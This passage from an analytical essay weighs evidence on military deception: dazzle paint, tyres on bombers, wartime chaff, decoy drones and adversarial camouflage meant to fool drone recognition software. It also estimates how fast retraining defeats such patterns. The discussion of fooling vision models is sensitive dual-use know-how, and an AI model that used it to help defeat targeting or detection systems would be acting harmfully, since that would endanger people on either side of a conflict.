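The Royal Navy had the same difficulty with dazzle paint, the high-contrast patterns it put on ships from 1917. By 1918, more than 4,000 British merchant ships and 400 naval vessels carried the patterns, according to the Australian National Maritime Museum (2014).

Newdick's claim that the same basic principle is at work on the Russian trucks is only loosely true. Norman Wilkinson, the marine painter who ran the British scheme, explained his aims in *Lieutenant Norman Wilkinson, to Rear Admiral Clement Greatorex, Director of Naval Equipment* (1917). He assumed a submarine would find a ship anyway, probably by her smoke. He wanted to mislead its captain about her size and course, which the captain needed to know because he had to aim his torpedo ahead of her.

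A drone can keep correcting its aim until it hits the truck, so it doesn't need to judge the truck's course from its shape. The stripes could help only by stopping the software from recognising or following the truck. Because the schemes for ships and trucks try to cause different mistakes, success at sea would be little evidence that stripes work on the road.

It is unclear whether dazzle worked at sea. In April 1918, the First Sea Lord proposed a committee to study the results month by month, although he thought it hardly possible to judge the paint's value in war conditions, according to Warshipsresearch's *British Committee of Dazzle-Painting appointed in April 1918* (2026). An Admiralty analysis of losses that year produced these figures.

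| | Dazzle-painted ships | Other ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings on which a submarine attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Torpedoed ships hit amidships | 41% | 52% |
| Ships over 5,000 tons | 38% | 13% |

The painted ships were attacked more often, but they were more likely to survive a hit, and fewer of the hits were amidships, which might mean that the paint had spoiled the submarines' aim. The difference in ship size, shown in the last row, could also explain these results. Large ships are more tempting targets and harder to sink, and a badly aimed torpedo that would miss a short ship may still hit the bow or stern of a long one. The Admiralty drew no clear conclusion.

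The American record is no better. After the war, the Americans celebrated that only 1 per cent of their dazzle-painted ships had been sunk, but they did not compare them with unpainted ones, as Meese and Strong (2025) note in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*. Yearly totals do not show whether dazzle worked either. Germany sank, damaged or captured 1,523 Allied ships in 1916, 3,725 in 1917, when dazzle was introduced, and 1,649 in 1918, according to Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024) in *Dazzle camouflage*. They attribute the rise to a threefold increase in U-boat activity, and historians usually attribute the fall to convoys.

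Individual accounts also conflict. One U-boat captain recalled that he could not make out a painted ship's course until it was within half a mile. In a footnote to Wilkinson's letter, the U.S. Navy's editors cite an authority who concluded that dazzle never fooled a German submarine. If the captain's story is true, that conclusion is too sweeping, but one case does not show that the paint saved many ships.

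### Blodgett's model ships

The first experiment to measure the effect came just after the war, in *Ship Camouflage*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Blodgett, 1919). Blodgett placed model ships on a turntable between a painted sea and a painted sky. Six observers looked at the models through a periscope and set a dial to the course each ship seemed to be on. He reported errors of up to about 60 degrees for his 12 dazzle designs and almost none for plain ships.

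Meese and Strong reanalysed his results and found that he had greatly overestimated the effect of the paint. His tables contained arithmetic mistakes, and he hardly described his tests of plain ships. After discarding 40 of the 288 measurements, Meese and Strong found that the paint made the bow seem to point about 7 degrees farther away from the observer than it really did. A larger error, of about 19 to 23 degrees, came from a tendency to see ships as sailing parallel to the horizon, with or without dazzle paint.

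Lovell and colleagues had found the same two errors when 16 people judged the course of a computer model of the liner Mauretania. The horizon error also appeared when the ship was plain grey. These results support the reanalysis, but the two studies are not fully independent because Meese worked on both.

In Blodgett's corrected data, observers misjudged a ship's course by an average of 31 degrees when it was coming towards them and 18 degrees when it was heading away. For a ship heading away, the effect of the dazzle paint partly cancelled the horizon error, so the paint may have helped the submarine.

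A 7-degree error in judging a ship's course might matter little. Suppose a ship 100 metres long is 1,000 metres from a submarine and approaching at 60 degrees to the line of sight. The torpedo travels three times as fast as the ship, and the submarine's captain judges the ship's speed correctly and aims at its middle. If he thinks the angle is 67 degrees, the torpedo hits about 19 metres ahead of the middle. It would still hit, 34 metres ahead of the middle, with an error of 15 degrees, which Blodgett thought would completely upset the submarine's aim. At twice the distance, the torpedo would miss with the 15-degree error but still hit with the 7-degree error.

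Wilkinson cared less about the final shot than about getting the submarine to take up the wrong position beforehand, when small errors matter more. If the submarine's captain misjudged the ship's heading by 7 degrees, then after 10 kilometres the ship would be about 1.2 kilometres from where he expected it. But he could look again in the meantime and correct his estimate.

The Admiralty painted thousands of ships without good evidence that the paint worked. Striped trucks are likewise evidence that some Russian units hope to mislead drones, but they are little evidence of whether the stripes work.

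### Tyres on bombers

Russian crews began laying old tyres on the wings and bodies of bombers in about August 2023. A commercial satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber with tyres on it at the Engels-2 air base on 28 August. Newdick reports that his publication, TWZ, was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare what their camera sees with a stored picture of the target.

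In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, said in a discussion of AI that with the tyres on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick takes her remark as confirmation of TWZ's theory.

Moore's remark supports a narrower conclusion, because she was describing how models respond to tyres, not why the Russians put them there. She named no model and gave no error rate in the remark, and she did not claim that tyres had saved an aircraft. Still, her remark is the best public evidence in any of these cases that software made the mistake. Central Command was using the Maven system that year, so she may well have known of such failures first-hand.

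The remark also concerns a different kind of software from the one in TWZ's theory. A recognition model is trained on many pictures of aircraft, and tyres hide part of the familiar outline. A missile that compares pictures needs only one good picture of the target. If the attacker can load a recent satellite photograph that shows the tyres, they will help only if the Russians have moved them since.

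On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian bomber bases with small drones that its security service had hidden in trucks and brought close to the airfields. Ukrainian video showed drones reaching bombers that had tyres on their wings. The attack destroyed several aircraft, though estimates of the total differ. This does not necessarily mean that the tyres failed.

By Ukraine's account, however, people steered the drones by video, and software was ready to take over if the connection failed. A pilot who knows he is over a bomber base will still recognise a bomber with tyres on it. The strike therefore shows that the tyres did not reliably protect against human pilots, but not whether they would confuse a cruise missile.

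To learn more from the strike, we would need to know which drones had switched to software and which of their targets had tyres. Even that might not be enough, because software that continues along a planned route, or towards a point the pilot has already chosen, does not have to recognise an aircraft. The attack does show that an attacker can get around a trick aimed at software by putting a person back in control.

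### False pictures of painted aircraft

RFE/RL reports that Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. This made it easy to believe that Iran had done the same during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel.

On 5 March, a Telegram user posted what looked like a satellite picture of an Iranian airfield. It showed two aircraft silhouettes with a bomb crater between them, where a third silhouette had apparently been. The caption said the U.S. Air Force had again bombed painted aircraft. The picture spread to Facebook, Threads and LinkedIn, and a website used it in an article about Iranian deception.

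Manojlović (2026) reports in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* that the picture was a fake made with AI. It contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add to their output. The news agency AFP also noticed that the silhouettes were identical and far too large for the nearby buildings. A separate detection tool gave a 99.8 per cent probability that AI had made the picture. The watermark is much stronger evidence than that score, because the tool is itself a classifier and can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

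Some posts also claimed that Iran had confirmed the trick, but Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found no such statement from the Iranian government or armed forces. On 4 March, Israel's military released real footage of a strike on what it described as an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. Social media users speculated that the helicopter was a decoy, but nobody has officially confirmed this.

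Iran may still have had decoys despite the fake pictures, since it had used them in its war with Iraq in the 1980s. But the fakes show how little a picture from social media proves by itself, and the striped trucks also became known through such pictures. The evidence for the trucks is stronger, because several images show different models and patterns. When RFE/RL asked Brave1 about them, its spokesman said that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage, but he would not discuss specifics. A satellite photograph from a named company, like the one of the bomber at Engels-2, would be better evidence that the trucks exist, though it could not show that a drone had missed one.

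## How quickly does a deception stop working?

Brave1's spokesman said that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage, so they may not expect any one pattern to work for long. To defeat a trick, the observer has to notice it, understand it, devise a reply and get that reply to the people and machines that need it. The slowest step varies. In 1943, Germany noticed and understood radar chaff on the first night but took months to field new equipment. An army whose software misses striped trucks might field a reply within hours but take months to notice the misses.

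### Why both sides held chaff back

By early 1942, British scientists had worked out how to fill German radar screens with false echoes by dropping foil strips, but the RAF did not use them until July 1943. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, named after the British codename for chaff, explains that the RAF feared Germany would copy the idea, and that Germany had held back for the same reason. The fear was reasonable, because anyone who picked up a strip could measure it.

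The British used the delay to modify their own radars to limit the effect of chaff, and Churchill then authorised its use, according to the RAF officer O'Dell in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, was so alarmed by German tests in 1942 that he banned further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the secret leaked. As a result, Germany had prepared no defence when the British first dropped chaff a year later.

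Britain probably lost aircraft by delaying its use of chaff. The RAF held it back for more than a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*, and in 1942 its bombers had a loss rate of 4.1 per cent. By early 1943, tests had shown that chaff would work very well, but the government still refused permission to use it (Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*).

General Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, thought after the war that the British had introduced chaff at exactly the right time. He believed German industry could have built large numbers of chaff-resistant radars if chaff had come earlier, but had almost no capacity to spare by July 1943, according to Weapons and Warfare. This explanation suited Kammhuber because it let him blame the factories for a disaster in his own defence system.

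### The raids on Hamburg

On the night of 24–25 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg. They dropped 92 million strips, which produced radar echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. Radar-guided searchlights waved aimlessly, and the British overheard one German controller complain, "I cannot follow any hostiles; they are very cunning." Twelve bombers failed to return, according to *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, a chapter of an RAF history.

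The table combines O'Dell's loss rates with those for Berlin in the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*.

| Night | Target | Bombers lost |
|---|---|---|
| July 1942 (no chaff) | Hamburg | 7.2% |
| 24–25 July 1943 | Hamburg | 1.5% |
| 27–28 July | Hamburg | 2.2% |
| 29–30 July | Hamburg | 3.6% |
| 2–3 August | Hamburg | 4.1% |
| 17–18 August | Peenemünde | 7% |
| 31 August | Berlin | 7.6% |
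| 3–4 September | Berlin | 6.3% |

In the four Hamburg raids of 1943, 87 of the 3,095 aircraft sent were lost, or 2.8 per cent. At the 1942 loss rate, about 127 would have been lost, so chaff may have saved around 40 bombers and their crews in ten days.

The table makes the German recovery look slightly faster than it was, because other conditions also raised bomber losses. The bombers flew through violent storms on 2–3 August, and lightning seems to have destroyed at least one. They attacked Peenemünde, a rocket research site, by moonlight and from low altitude, and Berlin was a longer flight through the defences. Still, within six weeks of the first raid, the RAF was again losing bombers at a rate it could not sustain.

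### How long each German reply took

| Reply | In use | Time after the first Hamburg raid |
|---|---|---|
| Single-seat fighters hunting by eye over the target ("Wild Boar") | 3 July 1943 | Three weeks before it |
| Twin-engined fighters joining the bombers along their route ("Tame Boar") | 17–18 August | Just over 3 weeks |
| Filters for ground radars | Mid-September | About 7 weeks |
| Chaff dropped by German bombers | 7–8 October | About 11 weeks |
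| New radar on most night fighters | Early 1944 | About 6 months |

The quickest reply to chaff was Wild Boar, a method the Germans already had. Historic Wings (2012) dates it to 3 July 1943, when German pilots began diving on bombers they could see against the lights of a city. Chaff could not disrupt Wild Boar because the method did not depend on radar. The historian Horst Boog explains in *Reaping the Whirlwind* that it worked well for former bomber pilots, who could fly on instruments, but that badly trained day-fighter pilots often could not find their way back to base and had to bale out.

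Some experienced crews also disliked the new method. The Government of Canada quotes one radar operator who said that his crew had been reluctant to try it and that a newer crew, less set in its ways, would probably have been more willing. His crew still disliked the method after shooting down two bombers over Berlin that night.

In the Tame Boar tactic, the Germans used the chaff to find the bombers. The cloud hid each aircraft but showed the route of the whole formation, so ground controllers broadcast a running commentary on the formation's course, and fighters flew into it and searched by eye. The RAF began jamming the commentary in late August. O'Dell credits the jamming with cutting losses to 3.8 per cent on the first raid, but the heavy losses over Berlin on 31 August suggest the benefit did not last long.

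New equipment took longer. Some filters used the Doppler effect to separate aircraft from chaff, since a moving aircraft shifts the frequency of its echo and drifting chaff hardly does. *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)* describes another device that let operators listen for the effect of a propeller on the echo. Against the first filters, the RAF needed about three times as much chaff for the same result. Germany designed a better filter, but by January 1945 it had only 40 to 50 in use, with 1,000 on order.

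The new fighter radar, the SN-2, used a wavelength of about 3.3 metres, so strips cut to 27 centimetres barely affected it. By early 1944 most German night fighters carried it. The RAF lost 9.5 per cent of the bombers it sent to Leipzig that February and 11.9 per cent of those it sent to Nuremberg in March. These losses were only partly due to the SN-2, because German fighters and ground stations had also learned to track the bombers by signals from the bombers' own radars.

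Chaff never stopped working against radar-guided guns. On 24–25 March 1944, strong winds scattered both the chaff and the bombers, and the guns shot down 50 of the 72 aircraft lost. At the usual ratio of 2.7 losses to fighters for each loss to guns, the guns would have shot down about 19. Bombers straying from the formation must explain some of the difference, but chaff was evidently still protecting bombers from the guns eight months after Hamburg.

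### A quieter trick lasted longer

The RAF also had success with Oboe, a system less conspicuous than chaff that guided bombers by radio signals from two stations in England. In January 1944, German engineers examined an Oboe set from a crashed aircraft. Within a week they were jamming the signals, and the share of accurate bombing fell from 90 per cent to less than 25 per cent.

The British had expected this and had new versions ready on other wavelengths. They kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy, so the Germans would go on jamming it. O'Dell reports that this worked for more than six months.

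German listening stations had picked up the new signal and even jammed it with makeshift equipment. The air ministry did not believe their reports, and the general in charge of signals did not learn of the new system until mid-June. The technicians' discovery was of no use until someone with authority accepted it.

The RAF was also slow to learn about the SN-2 radar, discovering it only in July 1944, when a German night fighter carrying one landed in England by mistake. The RAF then began dropping longer strips of chaff.

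### Updating software takes hours, but noticing may take months

Zhang and colleagues estimate how long the same steps would take for an AI system. Devising a reply would take days to weeks, distributing new software hours, and training people weeks. They call the time needed to notice an attack "highly variable", because it depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and any statistical alarms built into the system.

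These are estimates, not measurements, but a comparison with 1943 makes them plausible. Germany needed about six months to put new radars into most of its night fighters, while updating software requires no manufacturing. The estimate of hours assumes that the observer can get the update to every machine. Drones already in crates at the front would keep the old software until someone updated or used them.

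How quickly an observer notices a deception depends on whether it shows something false or hides something real. Suppose a pattern hides ten vehicles a day from the software, and people recheck one in every 100 of the places where the software found nothing. Even if they recognise every vehicle they look at, the chance that they find none of the hidden ones is 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent, after the first day, and still 37 per cent after ten days.

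Now suppose the deceiver sets out ten decoys a day instead, and people review everything the software reports. If the reviewers recognise only one decoy in five, the chance that they miss all ten on the first day is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. Zhang and colleagues add that decoys give the observer deceptive pictures for retraining the model. Observers therefore tend to discover decoys sooner than concealment, at least where people check the software's reports.

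A single discovery may not end a deception, because an officer who learns that the software missed one truck may blame the weather. Only a run of similar misses shows that the enemy has found a weakness. Even then, people can disbelieve repeated reports, as officials at the German air ministry did with those about the new Oboe signal.

### RAND's retrained radar detector

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well retraining works. They trained a detector to find and name ten types of military vehicle in radar images. Adding the simulated echo of a small reflector to each vehicle cut the detector's average precision from 57 to 32 per cent. When they retrained the detector on images with the reflectors in place, its average precision rose to 56 per cent.

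From this and similar reasoning, they conclude that an adversarial attack can be used only once if the observer discovers it. The reflector results are not enough to justify that conclusion, because the retrained detector was tested on the same kind of reflector in the same position, at the centre of the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could hide a scene completely. No amount of training can recover a vehicle whose echo is completely masked by the reflector's.

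The result is more useful as an example of retraining on artificial images. The researchers calculated the reflector's echo and added it to images they already had, so they didn't have to photograph a vehicle with a reflector on it. But they also tested the detector on calculated echoes, so the experiment does not show that it would work with real ones.

### How long could the stripes work?

Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the University of Texas, expects the stripes on Russian trucks to have a "brief shelf life". He says in the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes the trucks look unlike the images a drone's classifier was trained on. Ukraine would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Russia could then change the paint, and Ukraine would have to retrain it again.

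This deception was unusually easy to notice. Pictures of the trucks were on social media by late May 2026, and Russian bloggers themselves explained the deception, so Ukraine did not have to discover a pattern of missed trucks before it could start work.

Collecting thousands of images could take longer, because neighbouring frames of a drone's video are nearly the same and add little to a model's training. If each sighting lasts 20 seconds and the developers keep one frame a second, they would need 150 sightings for 3,000 images. At ten sightings a day, that would take 15 days. Someone would then have to draw a box around the truck in every image. At 30 seconds each, that is 25 hours of work, which a small team could finish in a day.

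Artificial images could remove most of this delay. Ukraine presumably has many pictures of plain Russian trucks with boxes already drawn around them. Software can paint stripes on those trucks without moving them, so the old boxes remain correct. Fang and colleagues used an image generator to design camouflage, and an observer could use the same kind of tool to prepare for it. But the model might learn some quirk of the artificial paint rather than how to recognise a painted truck. The developers would still need real pictures for testing, but 200 would take only ten sightings.

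Developers may also need fewer images than Humphreys suggests, since they can start from a model that already recognises trucks. Wang and colleagues adapted a detector to a new street camera with 780 pictures, although the cars looked normal and only the view was new. Newer models may be less sensitive to paint even before retraining. The larger detectors that Lou and colleagues tested kept most of their accuracy against camouflage designed for an older detector. But a small drone may not have a computer powerful enough to run them, and the general-purpose models that Fang and colleagues tested did badly against a different style of camouflage.

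These assumptions give a range of roughly one to five weeks. In the fast case, Ukraine takes two days to react, two to make artificial images, and three to train, test and distribute the new model. In the slow case, it takes a week to react, 15 days to collect real images, and two weeks for the rest. If the stripes seen in late May ever worked, they had probably stopped working against updated drones by early July.

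This supports Humphreys's view that the advantage would be short, though the retraining he describes need not take long. Real update times would make the estimate much better. The Radionavigation Lab reports that Ukrainian forces confirm they are continuously adapting, but it doesn't say how long each change takes. There seems to be no public figure from 2025 or 2026 for how long either army takes to update the recognition software in its drones.

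The stripes could even help the drones once their models are retrained. Civilian lorries rarely have zebra stripes, so a model that has learned the pattern can use it to tell an army lorry from a civilian one. Similarly, the chaff clouds of 1943 showed German controllers where the bombers were.

### The deceiver can change the pattern too

Humphreys is right that Russia could repaint its trucks, but repainting a large fleet takes longer than copying a new model to the drones. Copying the model to 1,000 drones takes little longer than copying it to ten, while each truck has to be painted separately. If workshops can paint 20 trucks a day, a fleet of 1,000 takes 50 days.

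Let *R* be the time the observer needs to field a reply to each new pattern, and *C* the time the deceiver then needs to field another pattern. The fraction of the time for which the deceiver has a working pattern is

*R* / (*R* + *C*)

| Observer's time (*R*) | Deceiver's time (*C*) | Share of time a pattern works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7 weeks | 13% |
| 5 weeks | 7 weeks | 42% |
| 5 weeks | 1 week | 83% |
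| 1 week | 1 week | 50% |

The deceiver gains a great deal by having the next pattern ready, as the British did with Oboe. Printed covers might be quicker to change than paint. Zhang and colleagues argue, however, that an enemy is unlikely to keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the observer can detect it within a few days.

The formula also assumes that the deceiver knows when a pattern has failed. In the earlier truck example, the Russian army might have to compare more than a thousand striped vehicles with more than a thousand unstriped ones to learn whether the stripes made any difference. It could instead change patterns on a schedule, but it would then sometimes replace a pattern that still worked.

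If a trick will work for only a few weeks, it might be better to save it for an important operation. Britain did this with chaff, and so went a year without using it. Russia seems to have put its stripes on ordinary supply trucks, which gave Ukraine time to study them before any major offensive.

### Does retraining against one pattern protect against the next?

Changing the pattern helps only if the retrained model has learned nothing general from the old one. A model trained on a single scheme of black and white stripes may learn to recognise that scheme and still fail on green swirls. If its training pictures show trucks in hundreds of random colours and patterns, paint no longer helps it predict the label, so it has to rely more on wheels, outline and other cues that paint does not remove. Geirhos and colleagues used the same idea when they repainted photographs to make a classifier rely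 less on texture.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that training a detector on patched images partly protects it. Training on cars with random patches greatly raised their detector's confidence on cars with an unfamiliar patch, but their strongest new attack still lowered that confidence to just under the usual detection threshold.

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly design new attacks against the current version of a model as it learns and add them, correctly labelled, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of this in 2014, and their digit-reading network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

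Training a classifier against one attack can leave it vulnerable to another. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of small colour pictures against a method that changes every pixel in a single step. It then recognised 95 per cent of pictures altered by that method, but none of those altered by a stronger method that takes several smaller steps. Training against the stronger method instead gave some protection against both. The classifier recognised 46 per cent of pictures altered in several steps and 56 per cent of those altered in one, but its accuracy on normal pictures fell from 95 to 87 per cent.

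The percentages from these experiments will not apply to paint on a truck, because the experiments allowed tiny changes to every pixel, while paint makes large changes to part of a picture. Covering every possible attack is probably difficult in both cases.

Another test by Zhang and colleagues shows when full coverage is realistic. Reducing the sampling rate of voice recordings by just 10 per cent greatly impaired software that identifies speakers, although people could not hear the difference. On average, this kind of manipulation cut the software's accuracy from 82 to 32 per cent. They suggest training the software at many sampling rates, which is feasible because a sampling rate is a single number and developers can cover the whole plausible range in small steps. A paint scheme, however, can vary in colour, shape, size and position at once, so even a large training set will contain only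 a small fraction of the possibilities. A deceiver who can test against a good substitute model can look for the possibilities missing from the training set.

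## When is a decoy worth its cost?

A trick that works for only a few weeks can still be worth using if it is cheap enough. Planners often judge this by the cost-exchange ratio, which is a measure's cost to one side divided by its cost to the other. If a $10,000 dummy draws a $100,000 missile, the ratio is 0.1, and anything below 1 appears to favour the deceiver. The ratio is easy to calculate, but it can greatly overstate or understate what a decoy is worth.

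### A $3 million missile and a $6,000 drone

In August 2024, Russia claimed to have destroyed a Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher in the Sumy region. According to Kyiv Post, Russian forces lost sight of the launcher after it fired. One of their drones then seemed to find it among some trees, and they fired an Iskander-M ballistic missile, which costs about $3 million. A blogger in Prague said the target was an inflatable decoy made by the Czech company Inflatech, but he is the only source for that claim.

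The Centre for Air Power Studies (2024), an Indian think tank, puts the cost of inflatable decoys at up to $10,000. The table compares that with the cost of the Iskander, two American anti-tank missiles (also priced by the think tank), and the Hornet, the attack drone Ukraine uses against Russian trucks.

| Weapon spent on a $10,000 decoy | Price of the weapon | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
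| Iskander-M | $3,000,000 | 0.003 |
| Javelin | $200,000 | 0.05 |
| Hellfire | $100,000 | 0.1 |
| Hornet | $6,000 | 1.7 |

Inflatech's dummies may cost more than $10,000, because they move under their own power and contain metal fibres that imitate heat and radar signatures. At ten times the price, the ratio would still be only 0.03 for the Iskander, but 17 for the Hornet. Cheap drones do hit decoys. In 2024 a Russian Lancet attack drone destroyed a wooden decoy of a Leopard 2 tank in the Donetsk region, according to Euromaidan Press, citing Forbes.

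Even at a ratio of 1.7, the dummy may have been worth its cost, because the ratio leaves out the real target it may have saved. Suppose the drone would otherwise have had a 1 in 20 chance of destroying a real launcher worth $4 million (both numbers are invented). On average, the dummy then saves $200,000, or 20 times what it cost. But a dummy that draws an Iskander saves no launcher if the Russians had not found a real one to shoot at. It then saves whatever else the missile would have hit, which could be worth much more or less than $3 million.

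The ratio also leaves out time. Alexander and Burlison point out in their Modern War Institute article on the false Patriots that a decoy delays the enemy's targeting even if he eventually recognises it. In a 1987 NATO exercise, a helicopter pilot hovering 200 metres from a dummy tank watched it and reported its position for several minutes, and never found the real tanks nearby. The Diplomat's *Deception Is Key to Chinese Military Strategies* (2020) describes this incident and adds that an enemy who attacks a decoy reveals his own position.

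*The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian troops set out shop mannequins as false defenders early in the fighting for Kharkiv, and that Russian artillery gave away its positions by firing on them. Exposing those positions probably hurt the Russians more than using up the shells did, but the cost-exchange ratio includes only the shells.

### Ten launchers and thirty decoys

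A simple model shows how many real targets decoys can save. An attacker has eight shots and the defender has ten launchers. Every shot destroys the object it is aimed at, and the attacker never fires at the same object twice. Without decoys, he destroys eight launchers.

The defender now adds 30 perfect decoys. The attacker has to choose at random among 40 objects, 10 of them launchers, so on average he destroys 8 × 10/40 = 2 launchers. If software rejects 90 per cent of the decoys and none of the launchers, three decoys remain, and he destroys an average of 8 × 10/13, or about 6 launchers.

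At $10,000 each, the 30 decoys cost $300,000. Without the software they save six launchers, at a cost of $50,000 per launcher saved, and with it they save about two, at about $160,000 per launcher. If a launcher costs millions, decoys are still a good investment even when software rejects nine in ten of them.

The model assumes the attacker finds every launcher, never misses, and has a fixed number of shots. Its result depends heavily on the number of shots.

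| Shots | Launchers destroyed, no decoys | With 30 perfect decoys | With 90% of decoys rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Decoys save launchers only while the attacker is short of shots. An attacker with 40 drones can hit everything on the field, no matter how much each decoy cost. So cheap drones threaten decoys mainly because an attacker can use so many of them.

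Assuming that the software never rejects a real launcher is also generous. If it rejects half of them, five launchers and three decoys remain, and eight shots destroy all five launchers, still more than twice as many as without the software. With 20 shots, the attacker would destroy five launchers with or without it. Strict software that rejects many real targets therefore suits an attacker who is short of missiles, but not one with plenty of drones.

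The 90 per cent figure may not hold against new decoys. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) criticised American missile-defence tests for assuming that the defence would know in advance what the warheads and decoys looked like, although a real attacker controls their appearance. An attacking army makes the same mistake if it tests its software on dummies it has already photographed. If the rejection rate fell to 50 per cent against an unfamiliar design, the army would destroy about three launchers. Even at 90 per cent, if the software rejected either all 30 identical dummies or none, the army would destroy 7.4 launchers on average, but only two in the one attack in ten when it rejected none.

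### Where does the 40 per cent come from?

Some articles give exact figures for the benefits of decoys. Supposedly, one decoy for each real target raises survivability by 40 per cent, and three for each halve losses of real equipment and make the enemy use 70 per cent more ammunition. *Weapons of mass deception* (2025), from the Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso, attributes these figures to Chinese analysis of the war in Kosovo, but gives no data or method.

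*The Strategic Role Of Decoys* repeats the figures. It cites a 2012 China Youth Daily article by Yongsheng Kang for the 40 per cent, and an article in The Business Standard, a Bangladeshi newspaper, for the other two.

The Diplomat's 2020 version instead reports an estimate by one strategist at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science that a one-to-one ratio is equivalent to a 40 per cent increase in friendly firepower. Firepower could rise because enemies who attack decoys reveal where they are, which is a separate benefit from survival. The article does not mention Kosovo.

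Such figures could hardly have come from Kosovo, where estimates of the number of tanks hit differ at least sevenfold. No single percentage would apply in every case anyway, because the benefit of decoys depends on how many shots are fired. In the model, one perfect decoy per launcher wastes half the shots. This raises the number of surviving launchers from six to eight (33 per cent) against four shots, and from two to six (200 per cent) against eight.

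The figures for three decoys are roughly consistent with each other. If the enemy fires 70 per cent more shots and a quarter of them hit real equipment, losses fall to 1.7/4, or about 43 per cent of their former level. Someone may therefore have calculated these numbers instead of observing them in a war. Because no data support them, all three figures should be discarded.

### Cheap looks and expensive patterns

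Software makes checking images much cheaper. A person who spends a minute on each image can check 480 in an eight-hour shift, while a detector running at 30 frames a second can check 864,000. Once the army has paid for the model and the computer, each extra check costs almost nothing.

Designed patterns also cost a lot to develop but little to copy. Suppose that developing an adversarial pattern costs $500,000 and printing each copy costs $100 (again, invented numbers). Ten copies would cost $50,100 each, far more than inflatable decoys. The pattern becomes cheaper than the decoys at 51 copies, and 10,000 copies would cost only $150 each.

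But retraining one model can make all 10,000 copies useless at once. If the pattern lasts five weeks, its $1.5 million cost works out to $300,000 a week, and the deceiver must then pay for another design. An inflatable costs more to copy but is harder to counter, because a model trained to reject good imitations of a tank may reject real tanks too. A designed pattern is therefore most worth its cost when the deceiver can put it on many objects quickly, before the observer notices it.

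Automated search also changes what a decoy uses up, because people still have to check what the software flags. Suppose software flags 500 real vehicles a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. That is about 17 hours of work, slightly more than two people can do in a shift. If the software also flags 1,000 decoys, the work grows to 50 hours, and two people could check only about a third of the reports, including about 160 of the real vehicles.

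Even if the enemy never fired a missile at those decoys, they would have kept him from checking more than 300 real vehicles. A ratio based on munitions would leave out that benefit and show the decoys as a pure loss. Ukraine's government-backed UNITED24 Media makes a related point, that uncertainty burdens drone operators even when they correctly suspect a decoy. Where machines do most of the looking, decoys may use up more human attention than munitions.

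### Russia's decoy drones

Russia uses many decoys in its air attacks on Ukraine. Its main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself. It usually carries 50 kilograms of explosives. In late 2022, Russia began planning to send unarmed imitations along with the Shaheds, according to the Associated Press' *Operation False Target*, named after the plan's codename.

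The best-known imitation is the Gerbera, which has a Shahed's triangular shape but a body of foam and plywood. The smaller Parodiya carries a lens that makes its radar echo look like a Shahed's. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, told the Associated Press that any of these drones is "just a point on the radar", with a speed, a direction and an altitude. A Gerbera costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*.

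The next table shows how the share of decoys has changed. The first figure is an estimate by British officials, reported in The Washington Times (2024). The others come from two analyses by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group: *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) and *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. Both analyses rely on official Ukrainian counts, which have listed attack drones separately only since September 2025. The table treats all other drones as decoys.

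| Month | Drones launched | Share that were decoys |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 2,300 | Up to 60% |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 42% |
| November 2025 | 5,447 | 38% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 40% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 34% |

The share of decoys has fallen, but their number has grown, from at most 1,400 in November 2024 to about 2,250 in April 2026. Frontliner reports that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, which would make decoys 45 per cent of the total.

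The newest figures are broken down by engine type and don't list decoys separately. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) quotes Ihnat as saying that Russia launched more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 propeller drones in October 2026. For November, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports 6,421 drones in night attacks, about 44 per cent of them jet-powered, and says Ukraine brought down 82 per cent. If the decoys still had the small petrol engines that Espreso described in 2025, they made up at most 56 per cent of November's total, and probably less, since many Shaheds also have propellers.

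### Shoot at everything?

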